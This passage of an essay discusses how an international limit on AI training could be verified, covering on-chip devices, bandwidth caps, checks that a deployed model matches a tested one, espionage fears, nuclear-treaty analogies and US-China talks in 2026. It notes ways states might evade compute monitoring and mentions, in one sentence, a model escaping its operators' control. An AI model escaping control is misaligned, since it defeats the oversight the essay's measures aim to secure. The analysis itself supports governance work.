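They list satellite images only as a supplement to these layers. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance, but they expect that a state could get around the on-chip and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

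The devices would mostly be used for a kind of bookkeeping. The operator would declare the work its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of it in a data center that both sides trusted. They would also check that the declared work accounted for all the available chip time. This approach is closer to nuclear safeguards than to a test ban. The 1 percent problem makes the checks demanding, and neither side yet has a data center that the other would trust.

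Scher and Thiergart discuss a simpler approach that limits how fast chips can exchange data with the outside. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to one another and a single slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry written answers but would be too slow for training a model jointly with other groups. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. SALT II similarly required visible differences between weapons that were otherwise hard to tell apart, but the chips' wiring would be indoors, where satellites could not see it.

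Companies have begun to test parts of such systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with rerunning work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, so the published failures will be more informative than the announcements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a system that works at scale may take "a few years of intense effort". Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who had continuing physical access to the chips.

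### Limits on models and algorithms

Unlike a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, a limit on computing weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would reach a level that once took 8 × 10²⁴. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities after training if it uses more computing on each question.

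The 2025 draft agreement would therefore restrict some of the research itself, including work on algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention faced a similar problem of detection, because the forbidden work went on in laboratories that looked like legitimate ones. Algorithm research may be even harder to detect, because it needs no special building, whereas the Soviet program needed factories and a test range. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which means depending on people like the Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik to come forward. Monitoring the chips might help a little, since researchers usually need a lot of computing to test whether a new method works on a large model.

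Other rules would require a model to pass certain tests before its owner could use it widely. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model in use was the one that had passed. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the tested model and the one in use in a protected area of the chip that can confirm that the model and its code are the same, but they doubt that present chips are secure enough against a determined state. They also consider the tests immature, so an inspector might confirm that the two models were identical without knowing whether they were safe.

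### Secrets and the demand for more access

Daley accepts the proposers' main practical argument that a state would find it hard to hide the training of a leading model completely, because it takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of power. But the other side would have trouble determining remotely what a visible site is doing.

His example is a US-Chinese agreement under which each side would declare large training runs in advance. The agreement would give warning of new models without limiting them. To check a declaration, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do secret government work.

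This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, but Daley thinks AI could turn it into a cycle. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. Better software for analyzing data could make the cycle worse, because neither side can know what the other will later learn from records it has kept.

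The Cold War record only partly supports this. Governments don't always respond to doubt by asking for more inspections. In the test-ban talks, the American demand fell from 20 a year to seven. Better satellites also made SALT I easier to agree on, but they were mostly used to count objects such as missile silos, and rivals had little to fear from an accurate count. They have more to fear from the inspection of a data center that serves both a private company and an army, which is closer to the inspection of Saddam Hussein's palaces.

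Daley's cycle is also weaker for satellite images, because a rival can take them with or without an agreement. This is a good reason to begin with rules that satellites can check. But those rules limit buildings, and a state may care much more about what a rival can do inside them.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is more hopeful about cryptography. One state could run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that it had used the right code and data. This might let a site prove that a run was below the limit without revealing the model. Daley agrees that such methods can restrict what a check reveals, but he considers it unproven that they would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. They also work only on declared computing, and can't prove that there are no undeclared chips.

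Daley wants specialists to measure how much information each method reveals and how well it detects cheating before governments settle their positions. He cites the scientists who spent two decades preparing the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and thinks the equivalent work for AI would have to move much faster.

### Politics, definitions and the nuclear analogy

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who have both worked on nuclear policy, welcome the technical work on AI but warn that it may not lead to an agreement. They acknowledge that the available technology limited nuclear verification, but say the main obstacles were political, both domestic and international. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) put more weight on verification, writing that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance.

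The history of inspections largely supports Panda and McKeon. Moscow refused inspectors for decades, then accepted them within a few years when its leadership changed. But technology may matter more for AI than it did for missiles. Inspectors could count missiles with tape measures once the politics changed, whereas two governments that fully wanted to verify a limit on AI training today would still lack proven equipment.

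They also call definitions "really annoying (and critical)", as the SS-19 dispute showed. A training limit would raise many such questions. For example, a company that stops training a model to change the data and then continues could call this one run or two. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, gives the example of an American executive order of September 2026 that uses "super intelligence" to mean everything people already called artificial intelligence. With that meaning, the term can no longer mark the point at which stricter monitoring should begin.

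Panda and McKeon also say that AI researchers often borrow from two kinds of nuclear verification but fail to distinguish them. The IAEA checks that civilian programs remain civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check limits on weapons that both possess. The 2025 draft agreement combines the two, with routine inspections of chips and separate checks by Washington and Beijing. The distinction affects what counts as suspicious. Most states under IAEA safeguards have no legal reason to possess weapons-grade uranium, whereas the United States and China would both keep large AI industries with many legal uses for the chips.

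In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) ask why AI's leading figures so often compare it to nuclear weapons. They think the more urgent task is to govern AI at home before building international frameworks. Panda still considers verification one area where the comparison is useful. Daley argues that the comparison is also limited because some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons, while a state that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept limits.

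Some supporters of international limits have also turned to domestic ones. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) with ideas for American regulation that might later expand abroad. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses.

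Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) proposes, as a first step, that companies report how much computing they devote to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the figures. He argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Audits inside American companies would also test the devices in a much less hostile setting than an agreement with China. Satellites would play little part, since the companies' main sites are already well known.

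### What governments had discussed by December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but as of early December 2026 neither had publicly proposed a verified limit on sites, chips or training. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled another dialogue for November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

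Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

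An incident channel needs less verification than a limit does, but it depends on each government to report its own accidents. A satellite would not reveal that a model had escaped its operators' control. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in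 charge of military AI* (2026).

That pledge would be among the hardest to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher but not the decision to fire it, and an inspector would have to see how a military commands its forces in wartime. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in weapons, though he considers many other AI agreements workable. The pledge is closer to the 1991 promises on short-range nuclear weapons, which neither side inspected. But those promises led to withdrawals that each government could announce and partly show, while a country that keeps a person in charge has nothing similar to show.

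Other governments have gone no further in public. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls by leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The planned exchange on testing could give specialists from both countries a place to start on verification, as Panda and McKeon hope, but the only subject announced so far is how each country tests its own models.
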